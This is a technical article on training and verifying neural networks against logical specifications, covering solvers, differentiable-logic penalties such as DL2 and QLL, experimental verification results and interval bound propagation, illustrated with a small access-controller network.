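# Training neural networks to satisfy logical specifications: what gradient descent and solvers can guarantee

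## What it means for a network to obey a logical rule

Training a neural network to satisfy a logical specification means choosing its parameters so that a stated requirement holds on every input the requirement covers. Ordinary training fits the network to a finite set of examples, and the good behaviour usually carries over to other inputs. That is enough for a film recommender, but engineers who want a network to screen malware, guard a login or steer a car may need a stronger guarantee. To get one, they combine machine learning with formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proofs to establish how programs behave.

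### Layers, loss and gradient descent

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by constants (the weights), adds up the products together with one more constant (the bias), and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early and influential paper on proving things about networks, write a layer as

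$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i)$$

where $V_{i-1}$ lists the values of the previous layer, $W_i$ is a table of weights and $B_i$ lists the biases. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the function max(0, z): a positive number goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. (The final layer often leaves it out.) Without some such function a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear formula. With ReLU the network is piecewise linear, a surface of flat facets that meet at creases. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once someone fixes which ones are on, the rest is ordinary linear algebra.

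The weights come from training. The trainer starts with m labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss function L, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the label, and looks for weights θ that make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Squared error is a common choice for L. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that nobody trains networks on a count of mistakes because the count is not differentiable. A very small change to a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Logical rules cause the same problem because a rule is either true or false.

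Gradient descent is the procedure that follows the slope. From a random start it computes how the loss changes with each weight, takes a small step in the downhill direction, and repeats:

$$\theta^{j+1} = \theta^{j} - \eta\,\nabla g(\theta^{j})$$

Here g is the average loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice people compute the slope on a small random batch of examples at each step, since using the whole data set would take far too long. The procedure stops at weights that are good enough, without proving that they are the best. The m examples are the only inputs in the sum.

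### The form of a rule

A logical specification, or rule for short, is a statement of this form:

$$\forall x \in D:\; P(x) \Rightarrow C(f(x))$$

A network f obeys a rule if, for every input x in the domain D that satisfies the condition P, the output f(x) satisfies the condition C. The domain is usually a box, meaning that each coordinate of x has a lower and an upper limit. The inputs that satisfy P make up the condition region, and any output is acceptable outside it. A counterexample is an input in the condition region whose output violates C, and a single counterexample shows that the network does not obey the rule.

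Albarghouthi traces this pattern to the notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for ordinary programs, which states a "precondition" on the input and a "postcondition" on the output. A neural network is a program learned from data, and data cannot specify what must hold for all inputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, make this point about robustness, the requirement that a small change to an input should cause only a small change to the output. Robustness also covers inputs that are in no data set, so a network cannot learn it from data alone.

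For a reliability rule, consider the example in Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), *Vehicle*, a paper on a language for writing such specifications. A car drives along a straight road six units wide in a shifting cross-wind, and its sensor can misjudge the sideways position by up to 0.25. A small network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y and returns a change in sideways velocity. In words, the rule is that whenever both readings lie within 3.25 of the centre line, the network's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must stay within 1.25 of zero. In symbols:

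$$\forall x, y:\; |x| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |y| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x,y) + 2x - y| < 1.25$$

(Here C involves the input as well as the output, which is a harmless extension of the form.) Daggitt and colleagues use this rule about a single step of the network to prove a claim about the whole journey. They show by induction over time steps that if the network obeys the rule, the car never leaves the road, provided the wind shifts by no more than 1 per step and the sensor error stays within its limit.

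The security rule comes from Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. They want to detect cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such pages often run many background threads, or "web workers". The rule is that, all else being equal, a page with more web workers must never get a lower suspicion score. Writing j for the feature that counts them:

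$$\forall x, x':\; \big(x_j \le x'_j \text{ and } x_i = x'_i \text{ for every } i \ne j\big) \Rightarrow f(x) \le f(x')$$

In their illustration, the classifier breaks the rule if it scores a page with one worker as more suspicious than the same page with three. Their classifier is an ensemble of if-then clauses, not a neural network, but the same requirement applies to networks. Because this rule compares two inputs, it fits the form above only if one treats the pair as a single longer input and runs two copies of the network side by side. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that the standard query language for verifiers cannot express such rules without special tooling.

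Someone has to come up with the rule, and this may be harder than verifying that a network obeys it, as Albarghouthi and others believe. If the rule is wrong, a proof that the network obeys it is still valid but not useful.

### A small access controller

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It scores requests for access to a computer system. The input a is how much access the user requests, from 0 (a public page) to 1 (full administrative rights), and s is how strongly the user has authenticated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (say, a password and a hardware key). There are two ReLU units and one output:

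$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a + s - 0.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a - s), \qquad f = 2h_1 - h_2 - 0.3$$

The system grants access if f is positive and refuses otherwise. The rule is that weak authentication never gets anyone in:

$$\forall (a,s) \in [0,1]^2:\; s \le 0.2 \Rightarrow f(a,s) \le 0$$

The domain is the unit square, and the condition region is the strip along its bottom edge, a fifth of the whole.

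Suppose someone requests a moderate amount of access (a = 0.5) with very weak authentication (s = 0.1). Then $h_1$ = max(0, 0.1) = 0.1 and $h_2$ = max(0, 0.4) = 0.4, so f = 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.5. The system refuses the request, as the rule requires.

Now suppose a similar user requests full administrative rights, with a = 1 and s = 0.2. Then $h_1$ = 0.7 and $h_2$ = 0.8, so f = 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the system grants the request even though the user is weakly authenticated. This happens because the weights let a large request make up for weak authentication. Wherever both units are on, f simplifies to a + 3s − 1.3. Within the condition region, this is positive only in a small triangle with corners at (0.7, 0.2), (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.1). The triangle covers 1.5 per cent of the square, or 7.5 per cent of the condition region.

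Lowering the final constant from −0.3 to −3 is enough to make this network obey the rule, because f is then never positive. But it also means the network admits nobody, including the administrator with the hardware key. A rule on its own is never the whole task, so Chen and colleagues state the task as a constrained one: among all the weights for which the rules hold, find those with the smallest loss on the training data.

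### What the solvers do

A person can find the triangle by hand when there are two units, but three hundred units require a solver, a general-purpose program that takes a list of constraints and either returns values that satisfy them or reports that no such values exist.

A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver finds the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. For example, suppose the goal is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4.5, x ≤ 2.5 and y ≥ 0, with x an integer. The best value is 11, at x = 2 and y = 2.5; if x could be fractional, it would be 11.5. Whole numbers matter for networks because a ReLU is either on or off. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the standard encoding adds one integer variable per ReLU to record its state.

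An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether a formula can be true. The formula may join statements about numbers with "and", "or" and "not". For example, x > 2 and "x + y < 1 or y > 5" can hold together, as they do at x = 3, y = 6. They cannot if y must also lie between 0 and 5. Albarghouthi notes that SMT and MILP are equivalent problems for linear formulas over the real numbers, and that a MILP solver may sometimes be faster. SMT applies more widely, since its formulas can also involve text strings or the exact arithmetic of a computer chip.

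MaxSMT relaxes the yes-or-no question of satisfiability by dividing constraints into hard ones, which any solution must satisfy, and soft ones, of which the solver satisfies as many as it can. If x ≤ 3 is hard and x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2 and x ≥ 5 are soft, the solver might return x = 2.5, which violates only x ≥ 5. To apply this to training, one can make the rule a hard constraint and the correct classification of each example a soft one.

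Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A naive search over n ReLUs may have to split into $2^n$ cases. Their solver handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs each, a large step at the time, but according to the survey *When to Trust AI* (2023), its exponential worst case keeps it from large networks. Daggitt and colleagues report that the solver's specialised successors can verify properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. This doesn't mean that they can verify any property of any network that size, because the difficulty depends at least as much on the property and the shape of the network as on the number of neurons.

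### Unknown inputs and unknown weights

Verification and training can both go to the same solver with what looks like the same formula, and they are different problems.

To verify the access controller, a solver treats the weights as constants and the inputs a and s as unknowns. It searches for values of a between 0 and 1 and s between 0 and 0.2 that make $2h_1 - h_2 - 0.3$ positive, which would violate the rule. For this network, it would return a counterexample such as (1, 0.2). For a corrected network, it would report that no such values exist, which proves that the network obeys the rule.

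Training the controller means holding the inputs fixed and solving for the weights. The request (0.5, 0.1), which is labelled "refuse", gives $h_1$ = 0.1 and $h_2$ = 0.4, so $u_1$, $u_2$ and b must satisfy $0.1u_1 + 0.4u_2 + b \le 0$. Many values do, and they are easy to find because the inequality is linear in the unknowns, but satisfying it only ensures the correct label for that one request.

In *A Solver + Gradient Descent Training Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, Ashok, Nagisetty and colleagues (2022) observe that almost all earlier work that turned networks into solver problems aimed to verify them after training, with input data as the variables. In their own method, GDSolver, the variables are the network's parameters.

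Training for a rule needs both kinds of unknown in one question:

$$\exists \theta\;\; \forall x \in D:\; P(x) \Rightarrow C(f_\theta(x))$$

Finding weights for which the rule holds on every input is harder than finding weights for fixed inputs or checking every input for fixed weights. A box contains infinitely many inputs, so we can't write a separate constraint for each. If the solver treats both weights and inputs as unknowns, the formula contains products of two unknowns, such as $u_1 \cdot h_1$. These products are not linear, so the problem is no longer a MILP. A similar obstacle arises even on a fixed set of examples if the solver may change more than one layer, because weights then multiply weights. This is why GDSolver gives only the last layer to its solver and leaves the rest to gradient descent.

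### How strong a guarantee

People mean different things when they say that a network "satisfies" a rule. The meanings below run from weakest to strongest, with the faulty access controller as the test case.

1. *No violation on the test data.* The share of tested inputs on which the rule holds, its constraint accuracy, is 100 per cent. This is cheap and tells you little. Draw 100 requests at random from the square, and the chance that all of them miss the triangle is $0.985^{100}$, about 22 per cent. So better than one test in five would give this controller a clean record.

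2. *No violation found by an attack.* An attack searches for trouble, typically by following the slope of f uphill within the condition region. From (0.5, 0.1) the slope leads straight to the counterexample at (1, 0.2). From (0.3, 0.1) it doesn't. There the first unit is off, the slope points towards smaller requests, and the search comes to rest at (0.2, 0.2), on a plateau where f = −0.3 and there is no slope left. An attacker who started only from there would report that the network looks fine.

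3. *A proof in a small neighbourhood of each test point.* Around (0.5, 0.1), let both inputs vary by up to 0.05. Throughout that little square f equals a + 3s − 1.3, which is at most −0.3, so the rule holds for every one of the infinitely many requests in it. That is a real proof, and it has no bearing on (1, 0.2). Chen and colleagues object that results of this kind are informative only if the inputs met in use resemble the test set. In security they often don't: malware changes over time, and an adversary can deliberately choose inputs unlike any in the test set.

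4. *A bounded violation probability.* If requests arrive uniformly over the square, the chance that a random one breaks the rule is 1.5 per cent, and a proven upper limit on that chance is a guarantee about the whole domain. It is not strictly stronger than a set of neighbourhood proofs, since it allows some violations and they allow none where they apply; one could argue for the opposite order. It also depends entirely on the assumed distribution. For a reliability rule, where wind and sensor noise pick the inputs, that may be a fair bargain. For a security rule it is worth much less, because an attacker who has discovered the triangle will send (1, 0.2) every time.

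5. *A proof for every input in the domain.* This implies all the others, and no change in the distribution of inputs can undo it. Chen and colleagues call the corresponding property global, and it is what the symbol ∀ in the rule literally requires. The faulty controller cannot have it.

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network uses rounded ones. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that even a proof about the exact version does not automatically hold for the rounded one, and they cite work in which researchers searched for and found inputs that make a "proven" network violate its rule because of rounding alone. Proving the rule with a margin, say f ≤ −0.01 where the rule needs only f ≤ 0, is a sensible precaution, but how large the margin must be depends on the size of the rounding errors.

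### The 2022 question

In their introduction, Ashok and colleagues criticize gradient descent (GD) for giving no guarantees and for not easily handling the non-differentiable constraints typical of security and reliability specifications. GDSolver, as they built it, does not enforce such constraints either. They used it to get lower loss from less data, and their experiments measure loss and accuracy, not whether a network obeys a specification. Under future work, they write that it is "unclear how a purely GD-based method" could guarantee that a network adheres to security or reliability constraints. They believe that alternating gradient descent with a solver during training could ensure such adherence, at least probabilistically.

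They present this as a belief and acknowledge obstacles to it. Their solver handles only the final layer and assumes that this layer is dense, meaning that every output depends on every incoming feature through its own weight. That assumption fails for many specialised networks, such as the generative adversarial networks (GANs) that produce images. For highly non-linear constraints, they hoped to use other solvers, including SMT solvers.

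A solver rejects any weights that break a hard constraint, whereas gradient descent only moves towards a lower loss, which does not in itself guarantee that the constraint holds. *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes this weakness of loss-based training as an important open problem. Solvers have a limit too, since a hard constraint guarantees a rule only on the inputs it covers. In its image-classification experiments, GDSolver gave the solver 32 training examples at a time. Had those constraints included a rule, the solver could have guaranteed it only on those 32 inputs, the weakest guarantee in the ranking. The remaining questions are whether gradient descent, with the right quantity to minimise, can reach weights for which the rule can be proved over the whole domain, and whether a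 solver inside the training loop can cover all the inputs at once.

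## Training with penalties for broken rules, and why a low penalty is not a proof

The simplest way to train a network to follow a rule by gradient descent is to add to the training loss a penalty that grows as the network breaks the rule. A true-or-false rule has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so a differentiable logic translates the formula, piece by piece, into a number that varies with the weights. Training can then reduce that number along with the ordinary loss.

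### From a formula to a penalty

An early logic of this kind, built specifically for deep learning, came from Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*. Write ℓ(φ) for the penalty of a formula φ. The core of their translation is:

$$\ell(t \le t') = \max(t - t',\, 0)$$
$$\ell(\varphi \text{ and } \psi) = \ell(\varphi) + \ell(\psi)$$
$$\ell(\varphi \text{ or } \psi) = \ell(\varphi)\cdot \ell(\psi)$$

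The penalty for a comparison is the amount by which it fails. A strict inequality gets a fixed extra penalty ξ when its two sides are equal. "And" adds the penalties of its parts, so the total is zero only if both are zero. "Or" multiplies them, so one zero is enough. "Not" can be moved inwards until it flips a comparison, turning "not (t ≤ t′)" into "t′ < t", so it needs no penalty rule of its own. An implication "if P then C" becomes "not P, or C".

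For example, *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026) translates "5 ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ 10" into the penalty max(0, 5 − f(x)) + max(0, f(x) − 10). The penalty is 2 for an output of 12 and zero for any output from 5 to 10.

The access controller's rule requires f ≤ 0 for any request with s ≤ 0.2. As a formula this is "s > 0.2 or f ≤ 0", so away from the boundary s = 0.2 its penalty is max(0.2 − s, 0) · max(f, 0). At (1, 0.15) the controller's score is 0.15, which clearly violates the rule, but the penalty is only 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. The first factor is small because the request lies near the edge of the condition region, which has nothing to do with the weights. Mixing input and output conditions also makes it harder to search for bad inputs, since the two parts can differ greatly in size and the search then works on only one of them. Fischer and colleagues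 therefore take simple input conditions, such as boxes, out of the formula and enforce them directly by moving any candidate input back into the allowed region. For the access controller, this leaves the penalty max(f, 0), applied only where s ≤ 0.2.

The penalty ℓ(φ) is provably zero exactly when the formula φ holds, but this theorem covers only one formula at one input with one set of weights. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that the theorem is of little use because in practice the penalty never reaches exactly zero. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a penalty of 0.01 is logically better than a penalty of 0.02.

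### The search for a bad input

A rule covers every input in its condition region, so penalising it only at the training examples would miss most of what it demands. The usual remedy is to look near each example for the input that breaks the rule worst. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, write the training objective as

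$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\hat y)}\Big[\, L(\theta,\hat x,\hat y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} \ell(\varphi)\big(\hat y, f_\theta(x)\big) \Big]$$

where L is the ordinary loss, λ is the weight on the penalty, and $B_\varepsilon(\hat x)$ is the cube of inputs that differ from the example $\hat x$ by at most ε in any coordinate. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at every training step, so trainers approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts somewhere in the cube, steps in the direction that makes the penalty larger, moves the point back into the cube if it has left, and repeats. After a fixed number of steps (20 in the MNIST experiments below) the trainer takes the point it has reached, treats it as fixed, and updates the weights to lower the penalty there.

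Whether a search finds a violation can depend on which function's slope it follows. For the request (0.9, 0.1), with both inputs allowed to vary by up to 0.1, the controller gives f = −0.1 at the centre and f = +0.3 at the corner (1, 0.2), so the corner breaks the rule. The penalty max(f, 0) is flat around the centre, so a search that starts there and follows the penalty's slope doesn't move and returns a penalty of zero. If the search follows the slope of f instead, it goes straight to the corner.

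The objective above maximises the penalty of the rule itself, as does the version in Flinkow and Monahan's talk. With DL2's translation, that penalty is flat wherever the rule already holds, so the search has no slope to follow there. Fischer and colleagues' search avoids this by minimising the penalty of the *negated* rule, which still has a slope where the rule holds.

### Penalties that keep their slope

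Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues published in May 2026, removes the cut-off at zero. The penalty for t ≤ t′ is simply t − t′, so a negative value records how much room is left. For "and" and "or" they use smooth versions of the maximum and the minimum:

$$\ell(\varphi \text{ and } \psi) = \tfrac{1}{p}\log\!\big(e^{pa}+e^{pb}\big), \qquad \ell(\varphi \text{ or } \psi) = -\tfrac{1}{p}\log\!\big(e^{-pa}+e^{-pb}\big)$$

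Here a and b are the penalties of the two parts, and the "hardness" p controls how closely the formulas approximate the true maximum and minimum. With a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and p = 5, "and" gives about 0.36 (the true maximum is 0.3) and "or" gives about 0.04 (the true minimum is 0.1).

The smoothing matters because a plain maximum depends only on the larger of its two arguments. If one requirement fails by 0.30 and another by 0.29, all of the gradient goes to the first, although both need fixing. In QLL's "and", for failures $a$ and $b$, the first requirement's share of the gradient is $e^{pa}/(e^{pa}+e^{pb})$. With $p = 5$, failures of 0.30 and 0.29 split the gradient roughly 51 to 49, and failures of 0.30 and 0.10 split it 73 to 27. The worse failure gets more of the gradient, but the other still gets some, a property called "shadow-lifting".

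Flinkow and colleagues cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no operation on two real numbers can be shadow-lifting, associative and idempotent at once. (Idempotent means that "A and A" has the same penalty as "A".) QLL gives up idempotence: at finite p, the penalty for "A and A" is (log 2)/p higher than the penalty for A. As a result, the penalty for "or" can be negative, which is supposed to mean that the formula holds, even when both alternatives fail. If both fail by 0.1 and p = 5, the combined penalty is 0.1 − 0.139 = −0.039. "And" errs in the safe direction, since its smooth version is never below the true maximum. The theorem linking QLL's penalties to ordinary truth covers only the limit where p is infinite.

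### What a low penalty leaves open

Suppose we train the access controller on three weakly authenticated requests, (0.5, 0.1), (0.9, 0) and (0.7, 0.1). Its scores are −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, so it refuses all three. DL2's penalty and its gradient with respect to every weight are zero at each request, so the penalty no longer changes the weights. But the controller still breaks the rule at (1, 0.2), where its score is +0.3.

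The violating triangle fills 7.5 per cent of the condition region, so three requests drawn at random from that region would all miss it about 79 per cent of the time. Even a flawless search within 0.05 of each of the three example requests would find no violation, because the highest scores there are −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The penalty covers only finitely many neighbourhoods, so it can miss violations between them.

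PGD can miss the worst input in the cube, so the violation it finds may understate the worst one and gives only a lower bound. A proof needs an upper bound on the worst violation.

The weight λ determines how much breaking the rule counts relative to fitting the data. Suppose that only the controller's final constant b varies, and that the ordinary loss is (b + 0.3)², which is lowest at b = −0.3. The highest score in the condition region is 0.6 + b, so the rule requires b ≤ −0.6. With the penalty λ · max(0.6 + b, 0) and λ = 0.2, the total loss is lowest at b = −0.4, and the controller still admits some weakly authenticated users. The rule holds once λ reaches 0.6, but nobody knows that threshold in advance for a real network. If the penalty is squared, as is often done for smoothness, no finite weight is enough, because the remaining violation is 0.3/(1 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but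 never reaches zero.

Flinkow and colleagues set λ automatically, so that the penalty's gradient is always half as long as the ordinary loss's gradient. This is a sensible way to compare logics fairly, but it means that wherever the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, training follows the data and not the rule. How much the rule and the data conflict varies a lot between tasks. Flinkow and Monahan describe a controller for a gliding drone that has to pitch up in certain dangerous states. Without a penalty, it never did so on the tested inputs. With DL2's penalty, it always did, and an attack failed to find a violation in 95 per cent of cases, but its error on the ordinary task more than tripled.

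Gradient descent can also come to rest at a point where the rule fails. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, give a small example with a single number v, which must satisfy "v² ≤ −1 or 3v ≥ 2". The left side is impossible, so v has to be at least 2/3. Using a plain minimum for "or", the penalty is

$$\min\big(v^2+1,\; \max(2-3v,\,0)\big)$$

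If training starts at v = 0, the left side has a penalty of 1 and the right side has a penalty of 2. The minimum therefore selects the left side, which is impossible to satisfy and has zero slope at v = 0, so training stops there with a penalty of 1. Following the right side's slope would solve the problem, but the minimum ignores it. Averaging the two penalties instead gives a slope of −1.5 at v = 0, and v starts moving the right way. DL2's product would also get v moving here. Better connectives avoid this problem, but the penalty also depends on the weights of a deep network, and nothing rules out other points where training stops.

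Blocked gradients, bad stationary points and a small λ can leave the penalty above zero, which the trainer can see. Missed inputs and a weak search are worse, because the network can still break the rule when the measured penalty is exactly zero.

### Keeping a rule by dodging it

A penalty can also fall to zero for the wrong reason. The rule "if P then C" holds whenever P is false, so when P depends on the network's own output, training can remove the penalty by making P false instead of making C true.

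Li and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the training data and supplied a rule instead: if the network classifies an image as a 9 after a half-turn, then the upright image is a 6. They hoped the network would learn sixes from the rule. Training with DL2's penalty made the rule hold for 91.3 per cent of the sixes, up from 27.4 per cent without it. But the rule held in all of those cases because the network had stopped classifying the rotated image as a 9. The network recognised no sixes, and its overall accuracy of 89.3 per cent was no better than without the rule. Four other penalty methods in the comparison failed in the same way.

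Li and colleagues call this shortcut satisfaction. To address it, they give each alternative in an "or" a weight that is trained along with the network, so that different inputs can satisfy the rule in different ways. The resulting network classified 97.7 per cent of the sixes correctly and had an overall accuracy of 98.8 per cent.

The access controller cannot satisfy its rule this way, because the condition s ≤ 0.2 depends on the input, which the weights cannot change. It can still take a different shortcut and refuse everyone. A verifier would accept a network that uses such a shortcut, because the network does obey the rule as written.

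### Attack-tested and proved

Flinkow and colleagues measured how far apart "no violation found" and "no violation exists" are on trained networks. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and on 340 photographs of dice, of which they kept 68 for testing. For each rule they compared QLL with DL2, with the penalties of Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which also keep their slope after a rule holds, and in some cases with fuzzy logics, which use truth values between 0 and 1. They ran every configuration from five random seeds.

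They then attacked the networks with PGD around test images and, on a random subset of those images, ran the verifier Marabou with a limit of 30 seconds per query. Marabou either proved the rule for the whole cube around the image, found a counterexample, or ran out of time. In the previous section's ranking, even its successes count as proofs in neighbourhoods of test points, not over the whole domain.

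The table gives mean percentages of test images. It has two attack columns because an attack also needs a penalty, which it tries to increase, and the choice of penalty affects how well the attack works.

| Rule and data | Logic in training | No violation found, attack uses the same logic | No violation found, attack uses QLL | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class scores highest (MNIST) | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
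| | Gödel (fuzzy) | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| True class scores above a threshold (MNIST) | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Clothing never scores below footwear, or the reverse (Fashion-MNIST) | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | QLL, p = 1 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 2.0 |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite faces (dice) | DL2 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
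| | QLL, p = 5 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 |

The most striking result is in the Gödel row, where an attack using the Gödel penalty failed to break the network on 94.7 per cent of images. Random sampling in the cubes gave a similar figure, 95.3 per cent. Marabou proved the rule for none of the images. Only 0.4 per cent of its queries timed out, so it must have found counterexamples for the other 99.6 per cent. The network wasn't robust, and the attack had failed because the penalty it was climbing had too little slope. Switching the attack to QLL's penalty, without changing the network, cut its failure rate to 0.3 per cent.

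For robustness on MNIST (the first rule in the table), QLL's proved rate was 46.0 ± 23.2 per cent. DL2's was 10.4 ± 21.6 per cent, and STL, all four fuzzy logics and ordinary training had rates of zero. On the clothing and footwear rule, QLL reached 97.4 per cent with p = 1 and 87.2 per cent with p = 5, compared with 31.0 per cent for DL2 and at most 28.4 per cent for STL. Timeouts count as not proved, so these rates are lower bounds on the share of images where the rule holds.

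The tables in Flinkow and colleagues' paper don't fully support their claim that QLL consistently beats every other logic. QLL and STL have identical results on the threshold rule, as expected, because the rule contains no "and" or "or" and the two logics then compute the same penalty. On a dice rule that forbids predicting two opposite faces together, the best versions of the two are nearly equal, at 82.9 and 82.4 per cent. The figure of 46 per cent is also imprecise, since it comes from five seeds with a standard deviation of 23 points.

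The threshold rule also gives the cleanest comparison with DL2. Because the rule has no connectives, the main difference between the two penalties is DL2's cut-off at zero. The proved rate is 24.2 per cent with the cut-off and 93.4 per cent without it. The cut-off could hurt in two ways. It could leave the search for bad inputs with no gradient to follow, and it could stop training as soon as the rule barely holds, leaving no margin. Fischer and colleagues' original search, which works on the negated rule, might fix the first problem but would not fix the second. DL2 as originally designed may therefore be somewhat better than these results suggest.

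None of this makes a low penalty a proof that the network obeys the rule. Flinkow and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no bound linking the penalty's value to whether the rule holds. Capucci and colleagues prove that QLL's penalty matches a graded notion of how provable a formula is, but only for propositional formulas. These cannot include the requirement that a rule hold for every input, which is the source of the difficulty.

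### A toy car and five verifiers

The networks in those experiments were deliberately small and used layers chosen so that Marabou could handle them. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network for a practical task, steering a small robot car around a track of Lego road plates by finding the centre of the path in a camera image. The network had about 234,000 parameters and was trained on 385 labelled images. The rule it had to satisfy was robustness to slight changes in the image.

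They trained one network on the images alone and another with an added penalty for breaking the rule, based on Gödel's fuzzy logic. The penalty raised constraint accuracy sharply and improved predictions on attacked images. They then tried to prove that the networks obeyed the rule, but no tool could prove it for either network. They found that α,β-CROWN, which had won recent verification competitions, would need to be modified for a network that outputs coordinates instead of classes. Of four other verifiers, two did not support the network's operations, one failed with an error, and one returned "unknown".

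Another toolbox did compute limits on the output, for one example image 112 pixels wide. When each normalised pixel value could change by up to 0.001, the limits on the predicted horizontal position were 9 and 107 for the ordinary network, and 8 and 107 for the network trained with the penalty. When each value could change by up to 0.01, the limits covered the whole image for both networks. The penalty therefore did not tighten the limits for this image.

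Bukhari and colleagues take the wide limits as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. That may be right, but limits can also be wide because the method of computing them is crude, and the tools' failure doesn't show whether the rule holds. Their point about architecture is more useful. The network contained max-pooling and tanh layers, which many verifiers handle badly or not at all, so anyone who wants a proof would do better to choose the verifier before the layers.

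### Why people use penalties anyway

Penalties require relatively little computation. Fischer and colleagues report that each pass through the data takes roughly twice as long when the rule concerns only the training inputs, and roughly ten times as long when training includes a search for bad inputs. Flinkow and colleagues spent under four days of computing time training all their tiny networks and almost nine days verifying them.

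Penalties also work with almost any architecture and almost any rule. The penalty only has to have a slope, so the rule can be non-linear and the network can have layers that no solver can handle. Fischer and colleagues trained networks to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. On MNIST, the share of tested cases that met the condition rose from 0 to 100 per cent, while prediction accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a point. On Fashion-MNIST, the same rule lowered accuracy by nearly twelve points. Rules can also replace labels. The same researchers trained a network to predict shortest distances in a graph using only logical facts about distances, such as that the distances to neighbouring points differ by at most one. Its squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the correct answers.

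The best argument for penalties is their effect on later proofs.

On the clothing and footwear rule, Marabou could prove 19 per cent of cases after ordinary training and 97.4 per cent after training with QLL, though accuracy fell by three points. On the threshold rule, the share it could prove rose from 2 to 93.4 per cent, with accuracy almost unchanged. The verifier still produces the proof, but training with the penalty gives it a network for which a proof exists and is quick to find. Penalty-trained networks are also the natural baseline for methods that use a solver during training, such as DeepSaDe, whose paper includes that comparison.

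The obstacle to a guarantee is not gradient descent but the search that supplies the number it minimizes, since that search can miss the worst input. If the trainer uses gradient descent to lower a sound bound instead, meaning a computed limit that no input in the region can exceed, then getting that bound below zero proves the rule for that region.

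## Computing bounds that hold for every input, and training on them

Interval propagation is the least compute-intensive way to get the upper bound that a proof needs. It passes a box of inputs through the network at once and computes, for each unit, a range that is guaranteed to contain the unit's value.

### Ranges in, ranges out

A linear step computes $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If each $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, then z is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight sits at its lower one:

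$$\overline z = \sum_{w_i>0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i l_i + b$$

Swapping the u's and l's gives the lower limit $\underline z$. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range $[\underline z, \overline z]$ into $[\max(0,\underline z), \max(0,\overline z)]$. These two rules carry a box through any number of layers, for about the cost of running the network twice. (DeepSaDe uses the same rules to bound what reaches its last layer.)

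In the access controller's condition region, a runs from 0 to 1 and s from 0 to 0.2. So a + s − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.7, which puts h₁ in [0, 0.7]. Similarly, a − s lies between −0.2 and 1, which puts h₂ in [0, 1]. Since f = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.3, the upper bound on f is 2 × 0.7 − 0 − 0.3 = 1.1.

The upper bound of 1.1 is correct but far above the true maximum of 0.3. For f to reach 1.1, $h_1$ would have to be 0.7 while $h_2$ was 0. But $h_1$ is 0.7 only at (1, 0.2), where $h_2$ is 0.8, and $h_2$ is 0 only for requests with a ≤ s, where $h_1$ is also 0. Both units depend on the same a and s, but after the first layer the calculation keeps only a separate range for each unit and discards the relationship between them.

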